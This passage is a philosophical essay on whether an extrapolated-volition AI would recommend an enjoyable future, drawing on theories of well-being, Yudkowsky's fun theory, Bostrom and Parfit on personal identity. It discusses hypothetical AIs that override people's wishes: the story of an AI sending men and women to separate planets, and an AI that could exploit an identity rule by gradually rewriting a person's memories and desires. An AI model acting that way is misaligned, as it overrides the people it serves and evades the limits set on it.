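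The second requirement gives the actual Mara a say over which idealised version of her counts. Even if philosophers agree that full information and perfect reasoning are ideal, Mara herself, sober and calm, must care about what she would want in that state. Mathematics passes this test if she does care, even though she finds proofs boring, and fails if she thinks "That may be what she'd want, but why should it matter to me?" Passing would not show that mathematics is good for her, because Rosati offers only a necessary condition. *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"* (Norlin, 1995) explains that Rosati rejects definitions of a person's good in terms of what a fully informed self would want. CEV's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" similarly lets people's wishes help determine what the extrapolation counts.

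Hawkins doubts that any one set of ideal conditions could both make people reliable judges of their own good and be treated as authoritative by everyone in an ordinary state of mind. People disagree about which conditions to trust. Maud, for instance, might defer only to what she would believe after years of prayer. If years of prayer would not lead her to the truth about her good, caring about what she would believe under those conditions does not connect her to it.

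Hawkins prefers to ask whether the person responds positively when she actually has the supposed good. Hawkins's example is Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives Samia no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems to her to have no value, but she needs the money. Hawkins finds it incredible that writing could be intrinsically good for Samia at that time, whatever an idealised Samia might want. Hawkins proposes that something is intrinsically good for a person at a time only if the person has some positive response to it then, or has a continuing positive attitude towards it. If the person doesn't know about it, the condition is that she would have responded positively had she known.

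A difficult period can still be worthwhile on this view. Hawkins contrasts Samia with Maria, a gifted beginner who would flourish as a writer if she could endure the excruciating first few years. Persevering is a good choice for Maria because of what comes later, though the writing is not yet good for her in itself. Similarly, Mara's early boredom would be no objection to mathematics if she would come to love proofs. But if she would remain in Samia's condition for life, Hawkins would deny that mathematics was ever intrinsically good for her.

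But Hawkins does not require people to be attracted to their future good in advance. Martha, another of her characters, is an artist whose work draws on her recurring depression. Medication would end the depression and give her a wonderful life with healthy relationships, but it would slightly alter her personality and make her much less creative. Even if that life would be better for her, she may feel no motivation to choose it, especially if she cannot identify with the person she would become. So the present Mara's lack of interest in mathematics is not enough to show that a life devoted to it would be bad for her. On Hawkins's view, we have to know how the person living that life would respond to it.

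### Whether the disagreement is only about the word "enjoyment"

Hawkins counts valuing something as a positive response, even if it brings no pleasure. This suggests the dispute might be partly verbal. If we understand enjoyment broadly enough, perhaps anyone who lives a life she thinks worthwhile enjoys it, and an idealised self could never endorse a life that was worthwhile but not enjoyed.

On Heathwood's account, which resembles Parfit's Preference-Hedonism, an experience is a pleasure if the person having it wants it for its own sake at the time. He has also argued that hedonism and the desire theory, properly understood, are the same view of well-being. Fred Feldman thinks the pleasure that matters for well-being is an attitude of being pleased about something. Alwood reports that Feldman explicitly says such pleasures "need not have any 'feel'". Someone can be pleased about a fact,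 so this kind of pleasure need not be directed at an experience.

The following table applies these accounts to four versions of Mara, none of whom has any pleasant feelings while she works.

| Mara's condition | Pleasure as a feeling | Heathwood: an experience wanted for itself | Feldman: being pleased about something |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the experience of working through a proof, for its own sake | No pleasure | Pleasure | Pleasure, if she is also pleased to be doing it |
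| She would rather be elsewhere, but is pleased that she understands the theorem | No pleasure | No pleasure in the work | Pleasure in understanding it |
| She is pleased about nothing in her work, but judges it worthwhile | No pleasure | No pleasure | No pleasure |
| She sees no value in the work, though her idealised self does | No pleasure | No pleasure | No pleasure |

The first two versions of Mara show that some of the disagreement is indeed verbal. A hedonist who agrees with Feldman could approve of a life that a hedonist who thinks of pleasure as a feeling would consider empty. (The second Mara's pleasure in understanding would still have to outweigh her displeasure at being bored.)

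The third Mara is harder to classify. She judges her life's work worthwhile without being at all pleased about it. People with severe depression or self-loathing may be in roughly this state, though one might doubt that anybody could be. Alwood suggests that someone who loathes himself could be unmoved even by what he personally endorses. We could extend the word "enjoyment" to cover the bare judgement that something is worthwhile, but the claim that a good life must be enjoyable would then mean only that the person living it must approve of it, which is far from what hedonists had in mind.

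The fourth Mara does not enjoy her work under any definition of enjoyment, because the favourable attitude belongs to her idealised self and not to her. She is in the same position as Samia. Hedonists, hybrid theorists and Hawkins agree that her work is not intrinsically good for her. Under Railton's demand it might be, and under Rosati's it might be if Mara cares about what she would want under ideal conditions.

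### From what is good for Mara to what she would want

Suppose the hedonists are right and there is nothing good for Mara in a life of mathematics that she does not enjoy. It is tempting to argue as follows:

- A life of mathematics would not be good for Mara.
- Therefore, her idealised self would not want it for her.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because theories of well-being limit what can be good for a person, while an extrapolation predicts what she would want. People want many things that are not good for them. A hedonist can say that Heathwood's Samaritan and the hard-working parent really did choose what was worse for them.

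Hedonism does conflict with Railton's theory, because he defines a person's good as what her idealised self would want her to want. If that self wants an unenjoyable life for Mara, Railton has to call it good for her and a hedonist has to deny this. CEV contains no such definition. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky explained volition by analogy with expected utility, a way of assigning numbers to outcomes in decision theory. If someone's decisions satisfy certain rules of consistency, we can describe her as choosing the option with the highest expected number. Because the numbers are derived from the decisions, a high number for mathematics would mean that Mara's idealised self tended to choose it, and would not measure how much it benefited Mara.

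Descriptions of CEV sometimes blur the distinction between wishes and interests. The LessWrong wiki's summary of Yudkowsky's proposal describes an AI that would act "in our best interests", then explains this as doing what we want rather than what we tell it to do. That separates wishes from instructions, as in Fred's choice of box, but not from interests. An older version of the page quotes Yudkowsky distinguishing CEV as a starting procedure from CEV as "a Nice Place to Live". We could use a theory of well-being to judge whether the resulting world was a nice place to live, but a defender of the procedure needs a further premise to show that it would never lead to an unenjoyable world.

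For questions about how Mara's own life should go, the procedure could count only what her idealised self would want for Mara's sake, leaving out other people's needs and any ideals that don't benefit her. If hedonism is true and her idealised self knows it, the answer would be music. This would give the defender the right result, but it assumes that one theory of well-being is true and that better reasoning would reveal it. It also departs from the 2004 proposal, which counts people's ideals and their concern for others along with their concern for themselves.

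Alternatively, the designers could leave the wishes alone and add a veto to stop the AI from bringing about any life that its inhabitant could not enjoy. This would protect people from the majorities that worried Yudkowsky. But it would block the Samaritan's own choice, unless it applied only to lives that other people had chosen for the inhabitant. The designers would need a moral argument that enjoyment should override what people want on reflection, since a theory of well-being does not supply one by itself.

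The defender's least intrusive option is to argue that idealised people would care enough about their own well-being to choose enjoyable lives. Hawkins leaves open the possibility that anyone who sincerely believes a choice is best for her must have some motivation to make it. If this is right, and Mara's idealised self believes that music would be best for Mara, she has some motivation to recommend it, though she might care more about mathematics. The defender needs the wish for a good life to outweigh other concerns in enough people to determine what CEV recommends. The Samaritan's case shows that it need not do so in everyone. But she had to choose between her own happiness and everyone else's, and few people would face that choice when deciding what sort of future they wanted.

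## The case that people would, on reflection, choose a future that is fun

Heathwood's Samaritan might choose a life she will hate, but it is doubtful that many people would do the same. Most people want their lives to be interesting as well as worthwhile, and it is hard to see why knowing more would change that. Yudkowsky calls the study of what this wish involves *fun theory*. He set it out on a web page in 2002 and in a series of essays in 2008 and 2009.

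He was answering a worry about long lives and enhanced minds. As the LessWrong wiki's page *Fun Theory* puts it, people who greatly increased their intelligence might find every challenge known today boring. If so, idealised people who wanted to live longer and understand more might be choosing tedium without wanting it. A defender of the view that CEV would recommend a fun future therefore has three things to show:

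- People value lasting fun for its own sake, and would still value it after reflection.
- A future could supply enough of it, even for people much cleverer and longer-lived than us.
- Their other values would rarely outweigh it.

Fun theory mostly concerns the first two.

### Fun as solving new problems

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) thinks that solving problems could stay fun forever if each problem is new to the solver and breaks down into subproblems, which break down further. He allows that other activities might stay fun forever too. His example is a Rubik's Cube given to someone who has never seen anything like it. She has to discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces while leaving almost everything else in place. She may still enjoy solving a second scrambled cube, but she can't make that discovery again.

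The solver must also be emotionally involved at every level of the problem. Yudkowsky compares this to eating, where we enjoy the taste, the smell and the chewing rather than getting one burst of pleasure in proportion to the calories. Similarly, someone working on a problem should feel anticipation as she gets close to solving each part. Mara's mathematics has plenty of new problems with many levels, but she feels nothing at any level, so it is not fun for her. Her music can meet both conditions as long as she keeps learning.

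In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that fun problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and that this range moves as we learn. Learning uses up some fun by making problems too easy, and cleverer people learn faster, but learning also makes some impossible problems merely very difficult. For example, solving a Rubik's Cube makes it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes its moves. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore us, but they cannot understand the cube at all, and Yudkowsky thinks humans have far more ways of having fun.

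He also offers a rough argument about the quantity of fun. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size N, as 2^N. Only a small fraction are fun, and many of those teach the same lesson. But even if the supply of fun grew only as N², he thinks it would be more than anyone could get through before moving on to a higher level of intelligence. This is a conjecture, and in 2002 he admitted that he did not have the mathematics to prove anything of the kind.

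Yudkowsky cites the Busy Beaver problem against the worry that deep insights will run out and leave only trivial ones, such as the product of 845 and 109. The problem concerns Turing machines, a very simple kind of idealised computer. The task is to find the longest running time among all the machines with N internal states that eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. No single program can calculate the answer for every N. If one could, we could find out whether any given machine ever stops by running it for that long and checking whether it was still going, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle this for every machine. So larger machines must keep behaving in ways that no fixed theory fully covers.

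Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. He also concedes that you might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines. That is a serious gap, because the truths anybody would enjoy discovering could run out even if the supply of new truths is endless.

### Whether the supply of fun is infinite

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, state the question formally. They represent every possible mind and every piece of information as a string of symbols, and define a function, fun(x, y), which is either true or false for mind x and information y. It is true if x is able to turn y into knowledge and at least one of these conditions holds:

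- *Novelty fun*: x has never turned y into knowledge before.
- *Process fun*: x finds the process of turning y into knowledge fun, whether or not y is new.

Euclid could have had both process fun and novelty fun when he proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euler, who already knew the result, could have had process fun from finding a different proof. A biologist who discovers a beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun, and someone washing the dishes normally has neither.

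The definition is too broad. It counts anything new that a mind can understand as fun for that mind, so every theorem would be fun for Mara the first time she proved it. Yet Ziesche and Yampolskiy themselves say that people find many new things boring. We could add to the definition that the person must enjoy the novelty, but then an infinite supply of information would not guarantee an infinite supply of fun.

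Ziesche and Yampolskiy recognise this limit. In a table with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information, the columns go on forever, but a given person's row might contain only finitely many entries marked "true". They cannot prove otherwise, and they think it almost certain that some human minds do not have access to infinite fun. They are still optimistic, because technology has already given people more free time and more to do with it. The defender needs only enough fun to last as long as the people do.

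### Why anyone would keep the capacity for boredom

If the supply did run out, people might prefer to stop being bored. Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives in a simulated world and whose software gives him a new passion at random intervals. Peer has studied the brain for sixty-seven years and written more than three hundred comic operas. He is now making table legs, has finished 162,329, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

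Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Peer is enjoying himself, but he is not having what Yudkowsky would call fun. Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he had not learned from the others, and Yudkowsky thinks he might as well have modified himself to get pleasure from noughts and crosses.

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future. An intelligent agent does not need boredom to divide its time between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would research better methods until further research was no longer worthwhile, then use the best one over and over again. Boredom may have evolved because it made us explore, but Yudkowsky thinks we now want new experiences for their own sake, just as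 people enjoy sex even when they use birth control.

He does not want all repetition to bore us. Breathing is repetitive, and changing beliefs in response to evidence is too, at a very general level, but we need both to do anything interesting. The novelty should come in between, in the particular things we learn and do. Playing the same level of a video game forever should bore us even if the colours change slightly each time.

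The first reader to comment on the essay asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and when they want something new, such as a car, they often want it for status. Another reader pointed out that some people can play the same racing game thousands of times. Some of them may be learning more than it appears, but probably not all of them are.

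This objection weakens the claim that everybody wants complex novelty much more than it weakens the claim that people would choose lives they enjoy. Someone who never tires of bowling would enjoy a future full of bowling. People who removed their capacity for boredom, like Peer, would enjoy even making table legs. Boredom is a problem only for people who would keep that capacity and then either choose a dull future for other reasons or run out of new things to do. They would run out if the philosopher Bernard Williams was right that immortality must become tedious.

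### Challenge and steering one's own life

Yudkowsky summarised the series in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), written as advice for anyone imagining a world where people would want to live. He says that making life easier, like making a video game easier, does not always make it better. In *High Challenge*, he compares a life without challenges to staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He thinks we should remove drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than to eliminate effort.

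He also identifies two mistakes that lead people to endorse dull paradises. One is to imagine only the moment of hearing the good news. A tired, poor peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but he might not be having much fun two months later. The other is to fill paradise with things people think they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns for eternity, so that nobody dares to admit they would be bored. Knowing more and thinking for longer should correct both mistakes, which suggests that fewer people would favour a dull future on reflection than favour one now. The mistakes cannot explain away Mara's case, however, because we have supposed that her idealised self knows exactly how a typical day would feel.

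The wish to steer one's own life is more complicated. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You earned almost all of the money, but your work left you no richer, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would earn nothing. If it instead gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you earn another $999,750, it has helped you far more but also left more up to you, because every dollar you earn adds to your total.

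If people care about this difference, an AI could not satisfy them by arranging the most enjoyable life for each person. Yudkowsky suggests instead giving everyone a world with better rules, which would be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. The rules would be like gravity, which people do not pray to because they know it does not adapt to individuals. Yudkowsky counts steering one's own life as part of fun, but some people would use that freedom badly and enjoy their lives less than they would have under a more intrusive AI.

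### Changing surroundings before people

If we could change people without limit, we could easily guarantee an enjoyable future. The AI could recommend mathematics, table legs or an empty room, then alter everyone to love it. The claim that people would choose a fun future is trivial unless the future has to suit people roughly as they are, or as they would choose to become.

In 2002, Yudkowsky had few objections to altering emotions. If people felt that emotions they could switch off were fake, he saw no philosophical problem with removing that feeling. But he thought it might be self-delusion for someone who knows she is in a simulation to adjust her emotions so that she is still desperate to rescue an AI-controlled character.

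By 2009 he was more cautious. In *31 Laws of Fun* he advises looking at what changes to the environment can do before considering any change to minds, and then preferring small changes to large ones. He thinks that altering minds is harder and raises more ethical problems, and that we are bad at imagining the results. For Mara, this would mean offering her harder music, better instruments and other players before anyone considered giving her a passion for proofs.

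### A future people would enjoy but would not have chosen

Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009) describes an AI that follows this advice about minds and still does something terrible. Its programmer wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including rules against lying, arranging people's lives in detail and tampering with their minds. The AI concludes that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it will not do. So it sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else, and creates ideal partners for both.

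Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars, young again, beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. He wants his wife. The AI tells him that humanity will be considerably happier starting in about a week, and that his wife will not stay faithful for the decades it will take him to reach her. It knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had understood the consequences, but its programmer never made it care about that. About 89.8% of humanity has already asked for it to die. At 90%, a precaution takes effect and the AI disappears, leaving the new world in place.

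The story reverses Mara's problem, since Stephen will probably enjoy a life he would never have endorsed. It gives a reason to prefer a procedure like CEV to an instruction to make people happy. The AI already has the information CEV would use but doesn't act on it.

Several readers disagreed that the utopia had failed and thought it clearly better than the present world, since nobody ages or dies by violence. Yudkowsky replied that he would probably trade the present world for it, because people are dying now and the new world would allow more time to build a better AI. This is consistent with calling the utopia a failure, since a future can be better than the present and still be far from what people would choose if they had other options.

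However, the story also creates a difficulty for the defender, because we are meant to agree that Stephen would reasonably give up a happier life to keep his promises to his wife. If loyalty can outweigh a large gain in happiness, then enjoyment does not always decide which life is reasonable to choose.

### When every practical problem is solved

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more complete success, which he calls a solved world, where technology can do all the necessary work and reshape human minds. Much leisure would lose its point along with the work, because nobody would need to exercise if a drug could keep them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains.

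Bostrom treats pleasure, interest and purpose as separate problems. Pleasure is the easiest to supply, because people could control the brain processes that produce it. They could also eliminate the feeling of boredom, but their lives might still be uninteresting by some objective standard. Purpose is the hardest to supply when a machine can do everything better than people can. People could set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, and they might keep some purposes that depend on their own participation, such as honouring a tradition or a commitment to someone else.

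The abundance of pleasure in a solved world helps the defender, because few people would have to give up enjoyment to help others, as the Samaritan and the hard-working parent do. Idealised people would therefore have less reason to recommend such a sacrifice. But people would still have ideals about their own lives. Someone might refuse artificial pleasure because she wanted her feelings to fit her circumstances, or insist on doing difficult work without it.

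### From valuing fun to a fun future

Humans value fun, but that alone does not show that CEV would recommend a fun future, because the wish for fun is only one of the human values CEV follows. Fun theory is itself part of the complexity of value thesis, which holds that human values are many and do not reduce to one simple principle, and the more values people have, the more CEV has to weigh against fun.

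A defender could include many of those other values in the definition of fun. Yudkowsky already includes challenge, learning and control over one's life, and adding friendship and shared projects would be a small step. A broader definition makes it more likely that people would choose a fun future, but it weakens the connection between fun and enjoyment. If the definition is broad enough, a future rich in challenge, discovery and freedom could count as fun even if the people in it were rather unhappy. To answer our original question, the defender has to show that people would insist on enjoyment as well as the other values.

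The essays record what Yudkowsky himself finds appealing or horrifying, and the arguments over boredom and the Mars colony show that even his readers do not always share his reactions. He notes in the 2002 page that if morality is objective, fun might turn out to have nothing to do with it. The 2004 CEV text warns against trying to predict what the procedure would recommend, and it would be strange to exempt his own account of fun. The essays are better evidence of what some thoughtful people want now than of what humanity would want after extrapolation.

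### Treating a joyless result as a sign of error

The defender can reply that if an extrapolation recommends a future with no fun, that is evidence the extrapolation has gone wrong, just as a negative number for somebody's height is evidence of an error in the calculation. Whether this reply works depends on how often a *correct* extrapolation would recommend a joyless future.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 extrapolations are faulty, and that 30% of the faulty ones but only 2% of the sound ones favour a joyless future. Faulty extrapolations would then produce 30 joyless results and sound ones 18, so a joyless result would have about a 63% chance of coming from a faulty extrapolation. If 20% of the sound extrapolations favoured a joyless future, they would produce 180 such results, and that chance would fall to about 14%.

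The reply is reasonable if the defender has independent grounds for the lower figure, such as evidence that people who learn more and think longer about their choices rarely give up enjoyment, but it is circular if the only grounds are the disputed claim that people would, on reflection, want fun. Calling every joyless extrapolation faulty by definition would be worse, because designers who reran the procedure until it produced a fun future would learn nothing about whether people wanted one.

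They could instead treat a joyless result as a reason to investigate. If the system recommended mathematics for Mara, they could check whether its model of her correctly predicted when she gets bored and what choices she had already made, and whether she could follow the reasoning that led from music to proofs. A failure on any of these checks would be evidence of error, even if the designers did not assume that she wants fun. If the model passed them all, the designers would have to take seriously the possibility that Mara, on reflection, cares more about something other than fun.

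## The requirement that the inhabitant be the same person

Suppose the designers check the model of Mara and find nothing wrong with it. On reflection, she really would care more about understanding mathematics than about enjoying her days. They could still relieve her boredom by changing her so that she enjoys proofs. She would then enjoy the life her idealised preferences endorse.

However, Mara may not be the one who benefits. If the AI leaves her as she is, she lives a life she finds dull. If it changes her enough to enjoy the mathematics, the person enjoying it may no longer be Mara. The identity constraint prevents the AI from replacing her with someone else who would be content, but it may also rule out the only change that would end her boredom.

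This is a dilemma only if every change large enough to make her enjoy mathematics is too large for her to survive. If a good teacher could bring her to enjoy it in two years, she could do so and still be the same person. But suppose her idealised self recommended ten thousand years of wordless contemplation, without food, sleep or friends. Anyone who enjoyed that might have very little in common with her. So we need to know how much change a person can survive, and whether it matters how the change comes about.

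### Williams on a future worth wanting

Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma about immortality in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the same age for three hundred years. She has grown tired of everything, and at the end she welcomes death.

According to *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020), Williams argues that death is, other things being equal, bad for the person who dies, and that immortality would be intolerable. His argument for the first claim relies on what he calls *categorical desires*, which do not depend on the assumption that we will be alive. The wish to have a warm coat next winter is not categorical, because it matters to us only if we assume we will be alive. A composer's longing to finish a symphony is categorical. It gives her a reason to stay alive until the symphony is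 done, and death is bad for her because it would prevent her from finishing.

Williams then sets two conditions that an endless future must meet if I am to have reason to want it:

- It must clearly be me who lives in it.
- The state in which I survive must be suitably related to the aims I have now.

He thinks no endless life could meet both. As the New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) explains, an endless life would become unbearable if it changed too little, and would eventually become another person's if it changed too much.

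In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replied by distinguishing pleasures we exhaust, such as climbing a mountain merely to prove that we can, from pleasures we can return to after a suitable interval, such as good food and music. He argues that a life with a varied mix of repeatable pleasures need not become boring, however long it lasts. He also points out that people already expect their values to change. Someone who now loves the excitement of a city can look forward to old age even if she expects to want peace and quiet by then.

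The point about repeatable pleasures helps Mara only if she keeps playing music, because proofs have never given her any pleasure to repeat. The point about changing values is more useful to her. If she can look forward to an old age with different tastes, perhaps she can look forward to becoming someone who loves proofs.

Williams's second condition concerns Mara's aims, not her enjoyment. If she now wants to understand deep things, a dull life of mathematics could meet both of his conditions, at least for a while, because she would be the one living it and it would give her what she wanted. Williams worries that boredom would eventually destroy the desires that gave her a reason to go on. If she wanted only to play music, a mathematical future could serve none of her present aims, even if the person living it were very happy.

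### Counting the links between earlier and later selves

Williams does not say exactly how much change is too much. Parfit gives a rough measure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He counts the direct connections that make up psychological connectedness, such as memories and intentions. Two stages of a life are *strongly connected* if the number of these connections over any day is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in the lives of nearly all actual people. Parfit bases his criterion of identity on psychological continuity, the chain that these strong connections form.

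Connectedness can weaken over time even while continuity holds. If, for illustration, 95% of the remaining links to Mara at twenty survive each year, the share left after n years is 0.95ⁿ.

| Years later | Share of the original links that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 18 | 40% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 50 | 8% |

Mara loses only a small share of the original links each year, about 0.014% a day, so Mara at seventy is continuous with Mara at twenty. But she has lost more than half of those links by the fourteenth year, and only 8% remain after fifty. She has therefore survived if continuity is what matters, but most of what mattered has gone if it is direct connectedness.

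Suppose instead that the AI removes 60% of the links overnight. Ordinary life would also leave only 40% after eighteen years, but the overnight loss breaks the chain because fewer than half the normal number of links survive the night. A person can therefore survive a gradual change that would end their existence if it happened suddenly.

An AI could exploit this. If it replaced 45% of Mara's links with new memories and desires each night, 55% would survive from each day to the next, just above Parfit's threshold. After a week, fewer than 2% of the original links would remain. A rule that protected only continuity would allow this. The designers could add a limit on the total change, but a limit of half would also forbid fourteen years of ordinary life in the example.

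The philosopher Walter Glannon accepts a limit of this kind. He argues that nobody could remain the same person for more than about two hundred years, because memories and plans could not connect such distant stages of a life. If 5% of these connections were lost each year, fewer than one in 28,000 would remain after two hundred years. Nick Bostrom replies that some projects take centuries, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memories could preserve the connections. He adds that Glannon's argument would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and toddlers make no plans for middle age.

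Bostrom's observation about old people's memories also shows why the steady 5% is wrong, since some links last for life and others disappear in an afternoon. The links also differ in importance. Forgetting a thousand lunches would trouble Mara less than losing her love of music.

Parfit's example of a young nineteenth-century Russian shows how much a single link can matter to someone. The Russian, a socialist, will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only his corrupted later self.

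The older man might remember signing the document, love the same woman and keep most of his habits, so he could easily pass a test that counted psychological links. Parfit uses "later self" to describe weakened links, not to claim that a new human being has literally appeared. Still, he thinks the wife could reasonably feel that she owes her promise to the young man and that the older man cannot release her from it.

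An AI might replace Mara's love of music with a love of proofs and leave her memories and friendships intact. She too might insist beforehand that the resulting mathematician would not be her. Her opinion is surely relevant, but it can't always be decisive, or people could make any change to their tastes fatal by declaring them all essential. The older Russian also has interests of his own, since he will have to live without the estates.

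### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit's measure assumes that survival comes in degrees. Many people find that hard to believe about themselves. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, gives the example of a "hemisphere upgrade", which replaces half your brain with silicon circuits. Someone will wake up afterwards with many of your traits, and you want to know whether that person will be you. It seems that you will either experience waking up or not, with nothing in between.

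On this intuitive view, identity is a further fact beyond our psychological and physical characteristics. Parfit held the opposing view, that a person is more like a nation. Weir asks whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Once we know how far its people, territory, culture and politics continued, there may be nothing left to discover, and we have to decide how much continuity to require.

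On the intuitive view, the identity constraint has a clear meaning but is hard to apply. If Mara's survival depends on something like an indivisible soul, the AI cannot count her memories and desires to determine whether she has survived, so a cautious AI might refuse to make any drastic change. On Parfit's view, the AI can measure everything relevant, but the line between survival and replacement is partly arbitrary. It seems strange that something as important as Mara's life should depend on where we draw it.

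Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters, and one of his arguments is about branching. Suppose the AI copies Mara's mind into a computer and alters the copy slightly so that it enjoys proofs. If continuity is enough for identity, that mathematician is Mara. Now suppose the AI makes two such copies. They can't both be Mara, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be her. So neither is Mara, and the identity constraint forbids the AI to make the second copy. But the first copy's life is just as good, and its relation to Mara's original mind just as close, whether or not the second exists. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to say that Mara survives if there is one copy but dies if there are two.

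If he is right, the constraint protects the wrong thing, and we should care about the continuities themselves, such as whether someone will remember Mara's life and carry out her plans. Weir reports that Parfit thinks this concern should be weaker than our usual concern for survival, and should diminish as the continuities weaken. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), from a dissertation that develops the same approach, examines how changes in a person affect the degree of connectedness. The dissertation argues that we can rationally care about our future selves more than in proportion to our connections with them.

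Weir finds it hard to resist the step from Parfit's view of identity to the conclusion that identity does not matter, but he also thinks the conclusion gives us some reason to suspect the view. People want their friends to be happy, not just somebody with their friends' characteristics. He uses this to pose a dilemma for *transhumanists*, who want to use technology to overcome human limitations. Their reason for wanting to become *posthuman*, or radically enhanced, assumes that personal survival matters, which makes sense only on the intuitive view. But they think they could survive the change because they take identity to be just a psychological or physical pattern, which is Parfit's view.

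A similar problem arises for Mara. The point of altering her rather than creating a new mathematician is that she should be the one who enjoys the proofs. But the best reason to believe she could survive a large alteration is a theory on which it hardly matters whether the mathematician is her.

### Becoming Haydn and growing up

*Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (Walker, 2008) discusses how genetic technologies, nanotechnology or implants might make people smarter, longer-lived or more virtuous. The identity objection is, roughly, that someone who changed so much would be a different person, so the original would gain nothing.

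In 2008 Bostrom described the case of Joe Bloggs, who admits that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It does not follow that becoming Haydn would be good for Bloggs, because he would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and might well cease to exist in the process. But Bostrom thinks a person could become posthuman without ceasing to exist. If a scientist switched off ageing in someone's cells tonight, that person might worry that the treatment would go wrong, but not that its success would end their existence.

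He is less sure about radical changes to intelligence or emotion. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if:

- the change adds or improves capacities and sacrifices none;
- it takes place gradually, over a long time;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
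- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

He does not think a change must meet all of these. They suggest that Mara could avoid the dilemma by gaining a love of proofs without losing her love of music. She would then resemble a person who takes up a second hobby more than one who turns into Haydn. But if the recommended life had no room for music, she would enjoy the mathematics and miss the music. The AI could stop her from missing it only by taking away one of her basic desires, which is the kind of change we were trying to avoid.

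Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman to growing up. If your identity survived the enormous changes you have gone through since you were a baby, it should survive other changes no more profound, including some that would make you posthuman. If it did not, then losing your identity in that sense is not a misfortune, because nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. Either way, he sees no reason to hold technology to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion.

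This argument works well against a rule that prohibits all large changes, but it is weaker as a reason for altering Mara. A baby has no settled ambitions to abandon, and growing up gives it most of the abilities it will need to form any. Mara already has ambitions, and the alteration might destroy them. Bostrom partly allows for this when he says that Mr Bloggs might be so committed to his wife, who does not want him to become posthuman, that the change would be bad for him even if he survived it. So preserving Mara's identity would not protect everything she cares about.

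The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that the value of some experiences is relative to a species, so humans can reasonably prefer a human life even if posthumans would reasonably prefer their own. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he discusses changes that alter how people evaluate their own lives, and compares them with the alien takeovers in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. The people taken over are content afterwards, but their contentment gives nobody a reason to choose to be taken over.

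Agar's comparison shows why the altered Mara's gratitude to the AI would not be enough, since the alteration itself could have produced it. But education can produce gratitude too. People who learn to love opera through lessons are usually glad they did, and we don't dismiss their opinion because the lessons caused it. The important difference seems to be that Mara could follow a change brought about by lessons as it happened, understand the reasons for it and turn back, which an overnight alteration would not allow.

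### The difficulty of changing a mind gradually

Even if gradual change is safer, Yudkowsky thinks it would be harder than it sounds for the AI to change Mara slowly. Evolution adapted each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are, so an improvement to one part can disrupt the rest. He mentions Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which children are unusually sociable and lack the normal fear of strangers, but have difficulty with most kinds of thinking. On one explanation, the front of the brain is normal-sized but the back is smaller, so signals from the front have too much influence. Similarly, a stronger interest in abstract patterns might affect Mara's patience or her friendships.

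A sudden leap in intelligence would avoid the unstable intermediate stages, but Yudkowsky thinks making somebody a hundred times as intelligent in one step would amount to erasing and replacing them. He wants a superintelligent AI to find a gradual path that avoids both madness and replacement.

In his 2009 essay *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky considers what it would take for a man to become a woman in brain as well as body. If he fell asleep and a woman with such a brain woke up, he says, "I don't think I'd call her 'me'." Gradual change raises a problem with memory. A memory is a record of activity in particular circuits, so if those circuits have changed, the new person may be unable to understand what she remembers. Yudkowsky suggests keeping the old circuits alongside the new ones so that she could still recall her past as it had felt. No human has ever had a brain like that, so preserving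 someone's identity might require making them less human.

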